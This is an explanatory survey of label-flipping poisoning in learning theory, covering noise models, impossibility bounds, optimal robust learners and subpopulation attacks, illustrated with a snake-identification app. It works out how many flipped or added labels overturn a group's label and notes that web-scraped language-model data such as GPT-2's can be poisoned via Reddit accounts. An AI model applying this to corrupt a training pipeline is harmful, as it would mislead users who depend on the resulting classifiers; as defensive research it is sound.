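# Robustness of learners to label-flipping poisoning: impossibility results and the assumptions they rely on

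## What is label-flipping poisoning, and what does it mean to withstand it?

Label-flipping poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which an adversary alters only the labels of some training examples. Suppose a company is building an app that tells from a photograph whether a snake is venomous. An adversary with access to the training data could label every photograph of one venomous species "harmless". An algorithm that learns from this data has no record of the right answers other than the labels.

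Under certain conditions, no algorithm can work out from the poisoned data which labels were true, however much computing time it has. Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind, and each depends on assumptions about what the adversary can do and what counts as success.

### Learning from labelled examples

Binary classification means sorting inputs into two classes. In the snake app, the input x is the list of numbers (the features) that encodes a photograph, and the label y is 1 for venomous and 0 for harmless. A training set consists of n examples, each a pair (x, y). A learner is an algorithm that takes a training set and returns a classifier, which is a function h that assigns one of the two labels to every possible input, including those outside the training set.

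What connects the training photographs to the ones that users take later is the data distribution D, a fixed set of probabilities with which inputs of each kind turn up. The learner does not know D. It only receives independent draws from it, and later inputs come from the same D. In the simplest setting there is also a true rule c that settles the correct label of every input. The 0-1 loss charges a classifier 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the average charge over D is the classifier's error:

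R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner cannot compute R(h) because it has access to neither D nor c, but it can compute the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses, from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class H, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

With no limit on H the method is worthless, because there is always some function that fits the training set perfectly and gives arbitrary answers everywhere else. Theorists therefore usually measure how rich H is by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "venomous if longer than t centimetres" can give a single snake either label, but none of them makes the shorter of two snakes venomous and the longer one harmless, so the VC dimension is 1.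 Rules that assign one label to each of k species have VC dimension k. They can label k photographs, one per species, in all 2^k ways, but any k + 1 photographs include two of the same species, which always receive the same label. Classes of this second kind are the more relevant ones here.

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of success, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. A learner meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, it returns a classifier with error at most ε. In the distribution-independent version, this guarantee must hold for every D. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall the classical result that, ignoring computing time, a class can be learned in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

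In the realizable setting, some classifier in H fits the clean data perfectly, so the learner can reasonably aim for an error near zero. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the learner's error only has to be within ε of the error of the best classifier in H, however large that is. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that in the agnostic setting the same input may carry different labels on different occasions, which is one way to model noise.

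When an adversary flips labels, the training examples no longer come straight from the clean source, but Diochnos stresses that the error R(h) still refers to that source. A learner that reproduces the flipped labels makes no errors on its training set but fails by this measure.

### Flipping labels and adding examples

"Label flipping" refers to two different attacks in the literature. In the strict sense, the adversary changes the label of an example already in the training set, so a wrong example replaces a correct one. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same name for an attack in which the adversary can only add examples. The adversary takes inputs of the desired kind from their own data set, gives them the wrong label and adds them to the training set, leaving all the original examples in place.

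Which version of the attack is realistic depends on how the developers get their data. Jagielski and colleagues consider data gathered from the public, such as the web pages OpenAI collected for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI took pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so somebody with a few Reddit accounts could add pages to the collection but could not alter the rest. A dishonest annotator or an intruder in the database can change existing data, and so can flip labels in the strict sense.

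The two attacks also differ in how many labels the adversary must flip or photographs it must add. Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labeled snake photographs from five species. Four common species have 245 photographs each, and a rare venomous one has 20. The learner gives each species the label that most of its photographs carry, as ERM does when H consists of the one-label-per-species rules. To make the learner label the rare species as a harmless one, the adversary must flip 11 labels, which leaves 9 correct labels against 11 wrong ones. If it can only add photographs, it needs 21 mislabeled ones, because the 20 correct ones remain. Flipping takes fewer changes because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one.

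The poisoned fraction η is the share of the whole training set that the adversary corrupts, and ρ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples within one group. The 11 flips give η = 11/1,000, or 1.1 percent, and ρ = 11/9. The 21 additions give η = 21/1,021, about 2.1 percent, and ρ = 21/20. In both cases the majority changes as soon as ρ passes 1, but the second adversary needs nearly twice the poisoned fraction. A threshold for one kind of attack therefore has to be converted before it is applied to the other.

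Blanc and colleagues find the same factor of two in a more general setting. They consider learners that ignore contradictory examples, so a pair (x, 0) and (x, 1) has no effect on what the learner returns. Against such a learner, an adversary who can only add examples needs two insertions to flip one example's label, one to cancel the original and one to replace it.

### Who picks the examples that go wrong

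Learning theorists studied corrupted training data, which they called noise, long before anyone spoke of poisoning attacks. Four of their models matter here, and they differ in who selects the examples and what may happen to an example afterward.

| Model | Who selects the examples | What changes in them |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance: each example independently, with probability η below 1/2 | The label flips |
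| Nasty classification noise | The adversary, after seeing the whole sample, up to a fraction η | The label only |
| Malicious noise | Chance: each example independently, with probability η | Features and label, as the adversary likes |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the whole sample, up to a fraction η | Features and label, as the adversary likes |

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after the PAC framework. Angluin and Laird introduced random classification noise, the mildest of the four, in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1987). In 1993 Kearns and Li proved general limits on how much malicious noise any learner can tolerate. In *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz let the adversary see the whole sample before choosing what to corrupt. Nasty classification noise, the version of their model in which the adversary can change labels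 but not features, is the closest match to label flipping in the strict sense. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning, which targets a single group and leaves the rest of the data alone.

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, but only the first and last places are certain. A nasty adversary can do anything the other three can do at the same η. Random classification noise is a special case of each of the others, provided the number of corrupted examples can vary by chance, as it does in Blanc and colleagues' definition of nasty noise. The middle two can't be ranked against each other, because one adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can't change their features, while the other can rewrite whole examples but only those selected at random.

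In the snake example, the damage depends heavily on how the corrupted examples are selected. Let η be 2 percent, or about 20 corrupted examples out of 1,000. Under random classification noise, the flips are scattered over the whole set, and on average only 0.4 of them fall on the 20 photographs of the rare species. The probability that 11 or more of those 20 labels are flipped is about 3 in 100 trillion. Under malicious noise, chance still selects the examples, but the adversary can replace each one with a new photograph of the rare species labeled "harmless". The sample then contains about 20 wrong labels for the species and 19 or 20 correct ones. Under nasty classification noise, the adversary chooses which labels to flip and can flip all 20 for the species, leaving none correct. Under nasty noise, the adversary can also replace the 20 photographs with pictures of common snakes, which removes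 the rare species from the sample.

Malicious noise is therefore more like adding examples than flipping labels. Blanc and colleagues describe it as "additive" because the adversary can add bad examples to the clean ones that remain by chance, but cannot choose which clean ones to remove.

Diochnos calls a corruption process noise if chance decides where the adversary may act, and poisoning if the adversary has a budget and picks the targets. Both nasty models therefore count as poisoning, despite their names. He also discusses a fifth model with a similar name, malicious classification noise, in which chance selects the examples and the adversary decides whether to flip each one's label. In the snake data, that adversary could flip 0.4 labels of the rare species on average, no more than random noise does. A learner that withstands malicious classification noise can still fail against the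 nasty kind.

### Four things that "robust" can mean

Suppose the adversary flips all 20 labels of the rare species, which also makes up 2 percent of the snakes that users will photograph (γ = 0.02, where γ is a group's weight in the distribution D). The learner now classifies every snake of that species as harmless, but does as well as before on the other four species. Overall accuracy falls from 100 to 98 percent. The adversary could not have lowered it further with 20 flips, since each common species would take 123. Whether the learner has withstood the attack depends on whether we measure overall accuracy or accuracy on each species.

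In most of learning theory, the requirement is low overall error: the learner must satisfy the PAC condition on the clean distribution even though its training set is corrupted. If 2 percent error is acceptable, the learner in the example meets this requirement.

A bound on overall error does not ensure low error in every subpopulation. Overall error is the average of the errors within the groups, each weighted by the group's share γ of the population, so an overall error of at most ε guarantees only that the error within a group is at most ε/γ. If ε and γ are both 0.02, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Jagielski and colleagues design an attack that exploits this gap. They define target damage as the rise in error inside the chosen group and collateral damage as the rise in error outside it, and the adversary wants high target damage with little collateral damage.

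The adversary has some choice over what counts as a group. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close together by some measure of distance. They find these sets either by combining annotations, such as education level, race and gender in census data on income, or by running a clustering algorithm, with 100 clusters in their main experiments. A finer division gives smaller groups, which take fewer flips to poison. A guarantee of low error in every subpopulation therefore means little until the list of subpopulations is fixed.

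A stricter demand is that the learner answer correctly at one targeted test point. The adversary knows in advance which photograph the app will have to judge and can use the whole budget to change that one answer. Suppose 1,000 training photographs are spread evenly over 50 species, 20 for each, and the budget is again 20 flips. Overturning one species takes 11 flips, which leaves too few to overturn a second (ignoring ties). An adversary who doesn't know what users will photograph can therefore cause an error of at most 2 percent. An adversary who knows the next photograph can overturn whichever species it shows. The learner can thus be made to misjudge any photograph, even though no single poisoned training set pushes its overall error above 2 percent.

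The last meaning is that predictions do not change. The classifier that the learner returns on the poisoned data must agree with the one it would have returned on the clean data, either at a given input or everywhere. A proof that a given prediction stays the same for every corruption up to a stated size is called a certificate. This kind of stability can be checked without knowing the true label, but for the same reason, a stable prediction can be wrong. A stable learner repeats any mistake it would have made on the clean data. For example, an algorithm that calls every snake venomous, whatever the training data, has perfectly stable predictions but is wrong about every harmless snake.

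These two requirements are easy to confuse. In the paper that started the work on subpopulations, Jagielski and colleagues prove a result about the probability that the learner returns the same classifier with and without the poison. They summarize it by saying that some subpopulation attacks are impossible to defend against, which sounds like a claim about correct answers. But the clean labels in their model are themselves noisy, so the classifier learned from the clean data may not be the right one.

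The distinction makes little difference for the rare snake, because the clean labels were all correct. The problem is that after 20 flips, the training set is identical to the one an honest annotator would have produced if the species had been harmless. A learner that sees only this training set must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

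## When can no learner tell true labels from flipped ones?

The adversary can make the rare species' true label unrecoverable by flipping only about half of its 20 labels. Suppose it tosses a fair coin for each of the 20 photographs and flips the label on heads. The species then has roughly ten "venomous" and ten "harmless" labels. If the species had been harmless, this procedure would have been just as likely to produce these labels. The majority-vote learner gave the wrong answer only after 11 flips, but with about 10 random flips the data already favor neither answer, so no other method can recover the true label from them.

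Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, traces the general form of this argument to Bshouty and colleagues.

### Two possible truths, one data set

Suppose two functions f0 and f1 in the hypothesis class H agree everywhere except on a region A of the input space, where they give opposite labels. An input drawn from the distribution D falls in A with probability 2η. One of the two functions is the true rule, and the learner does not know which.

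The adversary leaves every example outside A alone. For each example inside A it tosses a fair coin and flips the label on heads. An example therefore ends up with a flipped label with probability 2η × 1/2 = η, independently of the others. That is exactly the budget in Blanc's definition of nasty classification noise, where the number of corrupted examples varies by chance around ηn. (With a hard cap of ηn flips the adversary would overrun it about half the time, so A has to be slightly lighter. The difference disappears as n grows.)

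The learner then receives the following labels:

| Where the input falls | Label if f0 is true | Label if f1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Outside A | f0(x) | f1(x), which is the same label |
| Inside A | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 |

The inputs come from D whether f0 or f1 is the true function, so a single poisoned example has the same distribution in both cases. The same is true of n independent examples, for any n. Collecting more data only shows more precisely that the labels in A are evenly split, which is true in both cases. Any learner therefore returns a given classifier with the same probability under f0 as under f1.

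It remains to count the mistakes. Write R0(h) for the error of a classifier h if f0 is true, and R1(h) for its error if f1 is true. Whatever label h gives to an input in A, that label is wrong under one of the two functions. So

R0(h) + R1(h) ≥ 2η,

and the two errors cannot both be below η. No learner can guarantee an error below η, even with unlimited data and computing time.

The adversary in this argument never looks at the sample, so it could choose its coin-tossing rule beforehand, like someone who instructs the annotators but has no access to the finished data set. In this weaker model, called agnostic noise, the adversary commits in advance to a noisy labeling rule that differs from the true one with probability at most η. Seeing the sample first helps the adversary little. In 2025 Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved that agnostic noise is equivalent to nasty classification noise,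 where the adversary does see the sample, up to polynomial factors in the number of examples and the running time.

### Heavy points and coin tosses

The bound doubles to 2η if A is a single input x\* with weight 2η, meaning that the same photograph appears repeatedly. A deterministic classifier, one that gives each input a fixed label, must label x\* either venomous or harmless, so it has error 2η under the function that gives x\* the other label. A learner that chose between the two classifiers by coin toss would still return the bad one half the time, and the PAC condition requires success with probability 1 − δ.

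A randomized hypothesis is a classifier that may assign an input a probability for each label instead of a fixed label. It can toss a fresh coin each time it classifies x\*. Half of its answers there are wrong, so its error is 2η × 1/2 = η under both f0 and f1. The deterministic learner has the same error when averaged over many training runs, but each run returns either a perfect classifier or one with error 2η, while the randomized learner has error η in every run.

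On the snake x\*, the randomized hypothesis does no better than guessing. Blanc argues that such a hypothesis is best read as stating a probability, and that in an uncertain setting, such as a weather forecast, a probability is more informative than a yes or no. That seems right for the snake app, where "50 percent" would be much safer than a confident "harmless".

If A consists of many inputs with little weight each, a deterministic classifier can do nearly as well by labeling a random half of them 0 and the other half 1. Its error is then close to η whichever function is true. Blanc proves more generally that when D has no heavy points, any randomized hypothesis can be rounded to a deterministic one with comparable error. The extra factor of two therefore arises only when D has heavy points.

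Blanc considers the 2η bound unsatisfactory for this reason, and adds that in practice a learner could memorize the labels of heavy points. But memorizing helps only if the adversary leaves most of a point's labels unflipped, and the adversary above leaves the two labels tied. The better reason to doubt that heavy points matter is that exact repeats are rare in data such as photographs. Even so, if a learner must give one label to a whole species, that species acts as a single heavy point, however many different photographs it contains.

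### What empirical risk minimization guarantees

For deterministic classifiers, 2η is also achievable, and plain ERM achieves it. The proof needs only that the true rule c belongs to H.

Since c is right on every clean example, it disagrees with the poisoned training set only on the examples the adversary changed, a fraction of about η. ERM returns the classifier h with the fewest disagreements, so h disagrees with the poisoned set on at most that fraction. On the clean training set, which the learner never sees, h may be wrong on all the examples the adversary changed. On the unchanged examples, h is wrong only where it disagrees with the label, which adds at most another η, so its total error on the clean training set is at most about 2η.

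The last step goes from the sample to D. If H has VC dimension d, a number of examples proportional to d/ε² is enough to ensure that, with high probability, every classifier in H has almost the same error on the clean sample as on D. The guarantee has to cover every classifier at once because the adversary's changes influence which one ERM picks. The result is

R(h) ≤ 2η + ε.

The proof does not rely on the features staying intact, so it covers nasty noise as well as label flipping. ERM also does not need η as an input.

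The figure 2η is ERM's error against the true rule. Accounts of agnostic learning often give an error of about η for the same situation because, as Blanc points out, they measure error against the corrupted labels.

### The same argument for malicious noise

Under malicious noise the adversary cannot choose which clean examples survive, and this changes the arithmetic. Diochnos presents a version of Kearns and Li's 1993 proof that needs only two inputs, u and v, and two functions in the class that agree on u and disagree on v. The distribution gives v a weight of ε and u the rest. Whenever the adversary gets the chance to corrupt an example, it inserts v with the wrong label. The learner then receives these examples:

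| Example | Probability |
|---|---|
| u with its correct label | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| v with its correct label | (1 − η)ε |
| v with the wrong label | η |

The two labels of v are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, or

ε = η/(1 − η).

At that point the data look the same under both functions, and a deterministic classifier has error ε under one of them. If the noise rate is higher, the adversary uses the excess to insert honest examples. Diochnos calls this technique the method of induced distributions. Kearns and Li stated the limit in terms of the target error. A learner that must get its error below ε cannot tolerate a malicious noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, which is about 4.8 percent for a target error of 5 percent.

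In a data set of 1,000 snake photographs with η = 0.05, about 950 photographs are clean. A species with a weight of 5.3 percent accounts for about 50 of them, so the adversary produces the tie by adding 50 mislabeled photographs of that species. An adversary who could flip existing labels could produce a tie on a species nearly twice as common by flipping 50 of its 100 labels.

ERM also matches this bound. The true rule c is wrong on at most a fraction η of the training set, so h is too. In the worst case, all of h's mistakes fall on the clean examples, which make up 1 − η of the set, so its error rate on them is η/(1 − η). The examples the adversary could replace were chosen at random, so the remaining ones are still a fair sample of D, and h's error rate on them carries over to D. This last step fails under nasty noise because the adversary picks which clean examples to remove, so the proof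 there had to add a second η to the bound on h's error.

### Can randomization always halve the error?

In the two-function example, the learner can identify where the labels are evenly split and toss a coin there. A realistic class contains many functions that differ in overlapping regions, and a single randomized hypothesis has to be close to whichever one is true. It was not obvious that a learner could find such a hypothesis with a reasonable amount of data.

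For malicious noise at rate η, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, proved that even a randomized hypothesis cannot guarantee error below half of η/(1 − η). They could approach that value only with more examples than there are possible inputs, in effect by memorizing the whole domain. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η), but their algorithm had to solve a hard combinatorial problem, and no one knew how to run it efficiently even with ERM as a subroutine. They asked whether a modest sample could reach one half, and remarked that the question did not look easy. Earlier, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* had announced a randomized-hypothesis algorithm that needs about d/ε examples and tolerates noise rates slightly above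 the deterministic limit of ε/(1 + ε).

The gap between the lower and upper bounds was wider for nasty noise. The two-functions argument gives a lower bound of η on the error of randomized hypotheses, while the best known algorithm, ERM, had an upper bound of 2η. Nobody had narrowed this gap since 2002.

Blanc closes all of these gaps. At η = 0.05 the best achievable errors are as follows, leaving out the ε that shrinks with more data:

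| Noise model | Deterministic classifier | Randomized hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | half of η/(1 − η) = 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, one learner for every D | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, learner knows D | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |
| Nasty classification noise | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |

The deterministic column shows the worst case, in which D has heavy points. If D has no heavy points, rounding brings a deterministic classifier close to the figures on the right.

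### How the optimal learners work

The row for nasty classification noise has the simplest proof, and it is the one closest to label flipping. Whichever function c is true, it disagrees with the poisoned labels on at most about η of the training set. It would therefore be enough to find a hypothesis h that satisfies

Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ Pr[c(x) ≠ y]

for every c in H at once, with both probabilities taken over the training set. The learner does not have to know which c is true. For the true one the right-hand side is at most η, so h differs from it on at most η. The adversary has not touched the inputs, so the same holds on D, up to ε.

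To show that such an h exists, Blanc treats the difference between the two sides as a loss. This loss is linear in the probabilities of h's answers, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to a game in which the learner chooses h and an opponent chooses c to maximize the loss. By the theorem, if the learner has a good h whenever it knows the probability that the opponent will draw each c, then a single randomized h does well against every c.

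When the odds are known, a good reply is for h to give each input the majority label among the opponent's possible functions, weighted by the odds. Whatever the training label y is, the majority label disagrees with no more of those functions, by weight, than y does. The inequality therefore holds on average over the opponent's choices. By the minimax theorem, the learner can then choose h, possibly at random, so that the inequality holds on average whichever function the opponent picks. In the final algorithm, Blanc replaces the weighted vote with a vote among about 1/ε² functions drawn at random. The learner needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

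For malicious noise the inputs themselves are suspect, and the condition changes. For every c in H, the learner wants

Pr[c right, h wrong] ≤ 1/2 × Pr[c wrong],

where "right" and "wrong" refer to the labels in the training set. ERM satisfies this without the factor 1/2, because it makes no more mistakes in total than c does. The factor 1/2 is the whole improvement. When c is true, h's mistakes on clean examples come to at most η/2 of the training set. Clean examples make up 1 − η of it, so the error is at most half of η/(1 − η).

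A plain weighted vote no longer satisfies the condition, because h must randomize its answer where the functions are closely divided. Suppose that 60 percent of them, weighted by the odds, give an input the label 1. Applying the inequality to both possible training labels shows that h must answer 1 with a probability between 2/3 and 3/4. Answering 1 with probability 60 percent is therefore not enough, and always siding with the majority is too much. Drawing seven functions at random and taking their majority gives 71 percent, which is in the permitted range. Near an even split, a vote of seven favors the majority label slightly too strongly, so Blanc's hypothesis uses it with probability 16/19 and a single random function otherwise, which gives 69 percent in the example. Votes of three or five favor the majority label too weakly near an even split.

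The majorities are barely more complex than H itself because seven is a small number, so a sample on the order of d/ε² is enough.

The learner finds its hypothesis by calling ERM repeatedly. It starts from any function in H, builds h from it, and uses ERM on a reweighted training set to find the c for which the condition fails worst. It then mixes that c in and repeats. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, the condition holds for every c, up to ε. The procedure is efficient only if ERM is, and Blanc and colleagues note that for most classes the brute-force search behind ERM is not. (Whether a fast algorithm exists is a separate matter from whether the data contain the answer.)

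### Why nasty noise costs more

The same learner has error 3η/2 under nasty noise. Among the examples the adversary left alone, it again misclassifies at most η/2 of the sample. It may also misclassify all the clean examples the adversary replaced, which adds η.

Blanc proves that no algorithm can bring this down to η if it must work for every D. To illustrate his construction, suppose the examples are photographs of snakes. There are many species, almost all rare, and any combination of labels is possible. Two species are common, each with weight η. The adversary removes nearly all the photographs of one common species from the sample and mislabels the few that remain, so that the species looks like any other rare one. The adversary then replaces the missing photographs with mislabeled ones of the other common species, whose labels are now evenly split.

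The learner can guess at random on the evenly split species, which adds η/2 to its error. It also misclassifies the hidden species, which adds η, because nothing in the data distinguishes that species from the rare ones whose labels are correct. The total error is 3η/2, minus a term that vanishes as the number of species grows.

A learner that knows D would detect that a species that should be common had almost disappeared. This brings the error down to η in the third row of the table. For each c in H, Blanc's learner estimates how many examples the adversary must have changed if c is true, counting both the labels that disagree with c and the shifts in how often different inputs appear. It then looks for an h whose distance from each c is no larger than the estimate for that c. The learner can use on the order of d/ε⁴ unlabeled inputs instead of a full description of D, provided the adversary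 has not corrupted them. Whether this learner can run efficiently with ERM as its only computationally demanding subroutine is an open problem.

The 3η/2 bound also answers a question from Blanc and colleagues. They showed how to convert any distribution-independent learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, and asked whether the added η could be smaller. It cannot, because substituting the optimal τ = η/(2(1 − η)) gives exactly 3η/2.

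### What the better error rates cost

The learner can reach the errors in the right-hand column only by giving up the guarantee that its answers resemble some rule in H. Blanc demonstrates this with a class in which exactly one input is positive. Suppose users know that exactly one of 20 equally common snake species is venomous, and the adversary relabels every photograph of it "harmless", which uses up a budget η of 5 percent. Every label is now "harmless", so each of the 20 possible rules disagrees with 5 percent of the labels. ERM has to pick one of these rules. Unless it happens to pick the right one, it misclassifies both the venomous species and the one it wrongly calls venomous, for an error of 10 percent, or 2η. Mixing the 20 rules at random gives at best 2η(1 − η), or 9.5 percent. Calling every snake harmless has an error of only 5 percent, but that rule is outside H because users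 know that one species is venomous.

"Every snake is harmless" is the best possible response as measured by overall error, but it is wrong about every venomous snake that users will meet.

Blanc shows that, for agnostic noise, reaching the optimal error is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from research on fairness. For any group that H can pick out, multiaccuracy requires h's average answer to match the average training label in that group, within a tolerance that is looser for smaller groups. A multiaccurate hypothesis therefore reproduces the poison in proportion to the number of labels flipped. If the adversary flips 10 of the 20 labels of the rare species, the hypothesis answers "venomous" about half the time, and if it flips 15, about a quarter of the time.

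Unlike ERM, the learner also has to know what kind of adversary it faces. Suppose two thirds of the labels on some heavy point are "harmless" and one third are "venomous". The probability that h answers "harmless" there must be at least 3/4 to be optimal against malicious noise but at most 2/3 to be optimal against label flipping, so no single algorithm is optimal against both. The learner built from votes of seven is a reasonable compromise, since its error under label flipping is at most 3η/2, below the 2η of deterministic classifiers.

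### What the argument takes for granted

Both functions have to be in the class. If the learner knows on other grounds that f1 is impossible, evenly split labels in A do no harm, because f0 is the only function left. For malicious noise the requirement is very weak, because the class only has to be distinct, which Diochnos defines as containing two functions that agree on some input and disagree on another. Almost any class worth learning is distinct. An example is the class of rules of the form "venomous if the snake has every feature on this list", where two lists may differ by a single feature.

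The region where the functions differ must also have a small enough probability relative to η. If f0 and f1 differ on 30 percent of inputs and η is 5 percent, the adversary can flip only one sixth of the labels there, and the rest identify the true function. More generally, the proof for ERM shows that it returns a classifier within 2η + ε of the true function, so if every two functions in H are further apart than that under D, it returns the true function itself. An adversary who flips labels can therefore make the true function indistinguishable only from functions close to it under D.

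In the distribution-independent setting, the person proving the theorem chooses D and can put exactly the weight the proof needs on the disputed inputs. Diochnos describes this as a long-standing weakness of PAC learning, because a learner that would do well on real data can fail on an artificial distribution. The bounds in the table hold for the worst D, so the damage may be much smaller for a particular D and class.

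Finally, the learner must have no information except the poisoned sample. The proof works because every observation is equally probable under f0 and f1. It fails if the learner also has one photograph from A whose label it knows to be correct, because the learner can then tell f0 from f1 however many other labels the adversary has flipped.

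## Why does a learner that labels whole subpopulations fail when most labels in one are flipped?

A learner that must give all photographs of a species the same label makes one decision per species. If it bases that decision on the labels it has for the species, an adversary can change the decision by outnumbering the correct labels for that species, whatever the rest of the training set contains. Jagielski and colleagues proved a version of this result for an adversary who adds examples, and Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, proved one for an adversary who flips labels. The main claim is correct in both papers, but the attack in the first proof produces a tie where it should produce a reversal, and some of the constants are wrong.

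### The data and the learner

Jagielski and colleagues model the data as a noisy k-subpopulation mixture distribution. It consists of k subpopulations that have no inputs in common. An input comes from subpopulation i with probability γᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. Within subpopulation i, each label is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. The distribution is called "noisy" because labels within a subpopulation can differ even before an adversary flips any. If pᵢ is 0.9, for example, about one clean label in ten is 0. If pᵢ is 0 or 1, all the clean labels in the subpopulation are the same.

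The learner is given the group of every input but not the weights. It receives the training set and a function C that maps each input x to the number i of its group. It returns a function f that assigns a label to each group, and a new input x gets the label f(C(x)). In the snake app, the learner can already identify the species in any photograph and only has to determine which species are venomous. Such a learner is locally dependent if f(i) depends only on the labels of the training examples in group i.

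The model is a simplified version of one that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 to explain why learners need to memorize individual examples when the data contain many rare groups.

Both theorems also require the learner to minimize the 0-1 loss on the training set. The total number of mistakes is the sum of the mistakes in each group, and each f(i) affects only the mistakes in group i, so the learner picks the majority label in every group, like the learner in the first snake example. ERM over all rules that assign one label per group is therefore locally dependent without any further assumption, except possibly in how it breaks ties.

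### The first theorem: adding a flipped copy of a group

The theorem of Jagielski and colleagues has two parts:

- For any data set of n examples from such a distribution, the adversary can add at most n/k examples so that every locally dependent learner that minimizes 0-1 loss returns the same classifier as before with probability below 1/2.
- If γ is the weight of the smallest group, fewer than 2γn added examples suffice with probability at least 1 − exp(−γn/2).

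The attack is the same in both parts. The adversary finds the group with the fewest training examples, copies it, flips every label in the copy and adds the copy to the training set. If the group has m examples, the attack adds m more. The k groups have n examples in total, so the smallest has at most n/k, which gives the attack size in the first part.

Jagielski and colleagues then argue by contradiction that the classifier changes. Suppose a learner returns the same classifier with and without the poison, with probability above 1/2. It then gives the smallest group the same label in both cases. But the learner gives each group its majority label, and the adversary has added enough flipped labels to change the majority in the smallest group, so its label must change. They also give an informal reason, which is again the argument about two possible truths. A learner cannot distinguish the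 original half of the enlarged group from the added half.

The second part needs an upper limit on m. Each of the n examples falls into the group of weight γ with probability γ, so the group has γn examples on average. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random variables lands far from its mean, makes it unlikely that the group has more than twice that number. (If another group happens to have even fewer examples, the attack is smaller still.)

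Jagielski and colleagues compare the two parts using n = 1,000 examples, k = 5 groups and a smallest weight of γ = 0.01. The first part gives an attack of 1,000/5 = 200 examples. The second gives 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 examples, with a stated probability of more than 1 − exp(−5), or 99.3 percent.

The second figure is so much lower because the groups in the example are very uneven. In general, 2γn is below n/k only if γ is below 1/(2k). With five groups of equal weight, the second part would give 400 examples and the first would still give 200.

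Both figures are upper limits on m. An adversary who can see the training set doesn't need either, because they can find m by counting. But in the threat model that Jagielski and colleagues use for their experiments, the adversary never sees the training set, so they have to choose a number beforehand. They can estimate a limit that depends only on γ and n.

### A group with 18 labels to 2

The effect of an attack depends on both its size and the labels on the added examples. Suppose the training set contains 20 photographs of a venomous species, and honest annotators have labeled 18 of them "venomous" and 2 "harmless". The adversary wants the learner to call the species harmless.

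| Attack | "Venomous" labels | "Harmless" labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 | Venomous |
| Flip 8 "venomous" labels | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Flip 9 "venomous" labels | 9 | 11 | Harmless |
| Add 16 photographs labeled "harmless" | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| Add 17 photographs labeled "harmless" | 18 | 19 | Harmless |
| Add a flipped copy of the whole group (20 photographs) | 20 | 20 | Tie |

Write a for the number of clean labels in the majority and b for the number in the minority, so that m = a + b. Flipping a majority label reduces the lead a − b by 2, and adding a wrongly labeled example reduces it by 1. The majority is reversed once the lead is negative, which takes

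flips: ⌊(a − b)/2⌋ + 1

additions: a − b + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With a = 18 and b = 2 these formulas give 9 and 17. For a species with 20 correct labels and no wrong ones they give 11 and 21, the numbers from the first snake example.

The flipped copy in the proof contains *a* labels for the minority side and *b* for the majority side. Adding it to the original group gives *a* + *b* labels on each side, so the attack always produces an exact tie and never reverses the majority. In the example, 2 of the 20 copied photographs are labeled "venomous", which helps the majority side. This is why 17 well-chosen photographs can reverse the majority, while the 20 copied ones only produce a tie.

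The attack that Jagielski and colleagues run on trained models is stronger than the one in their proof because it gives all the added examples in a group the same wrong label. Adding twenty such photographs would change the labels in the example from 18 against 2 to 18 against 22.

The two minority labels also affect the ratio ρ of poisoned to clean examples at which a group is tied. If all the clean labels agree, flipping and adding both produce a tie at ρ = 1. In the 18-to-2 group, flipping produces a tie at ρ = 8/12 and adding produces one at ρ = 16/20. The same threshold on ρ therefore applies to both attacks only when all the clean labels agree.

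These counts assume that the adversary picks which labels to flip. If the adversary flips t labels in the group at random, some flips turn "harmless" into "venomous", and the average lead afterward is

(a − b)(1 − 2t/m).

This is zero at t = m/2 for any a and b. An adversary who does not look at the labels therefore needs 10 flips to reach a tie on average, while one who does needs 8.

Researchers have derived the same counts for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give an input the majority label among its K closest training examples. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) proves that a lead of 16 survives 8 poisoned examples if ties go to the current winner, and 7 if they go to the rival. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) gives the number of examples an adversary needs to relabel as half the lead,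 rounded up. For a lead of 16 that is 8, which only produces a tie. When the lead is odd, flips cannot produce a tie, so all these counts agree.

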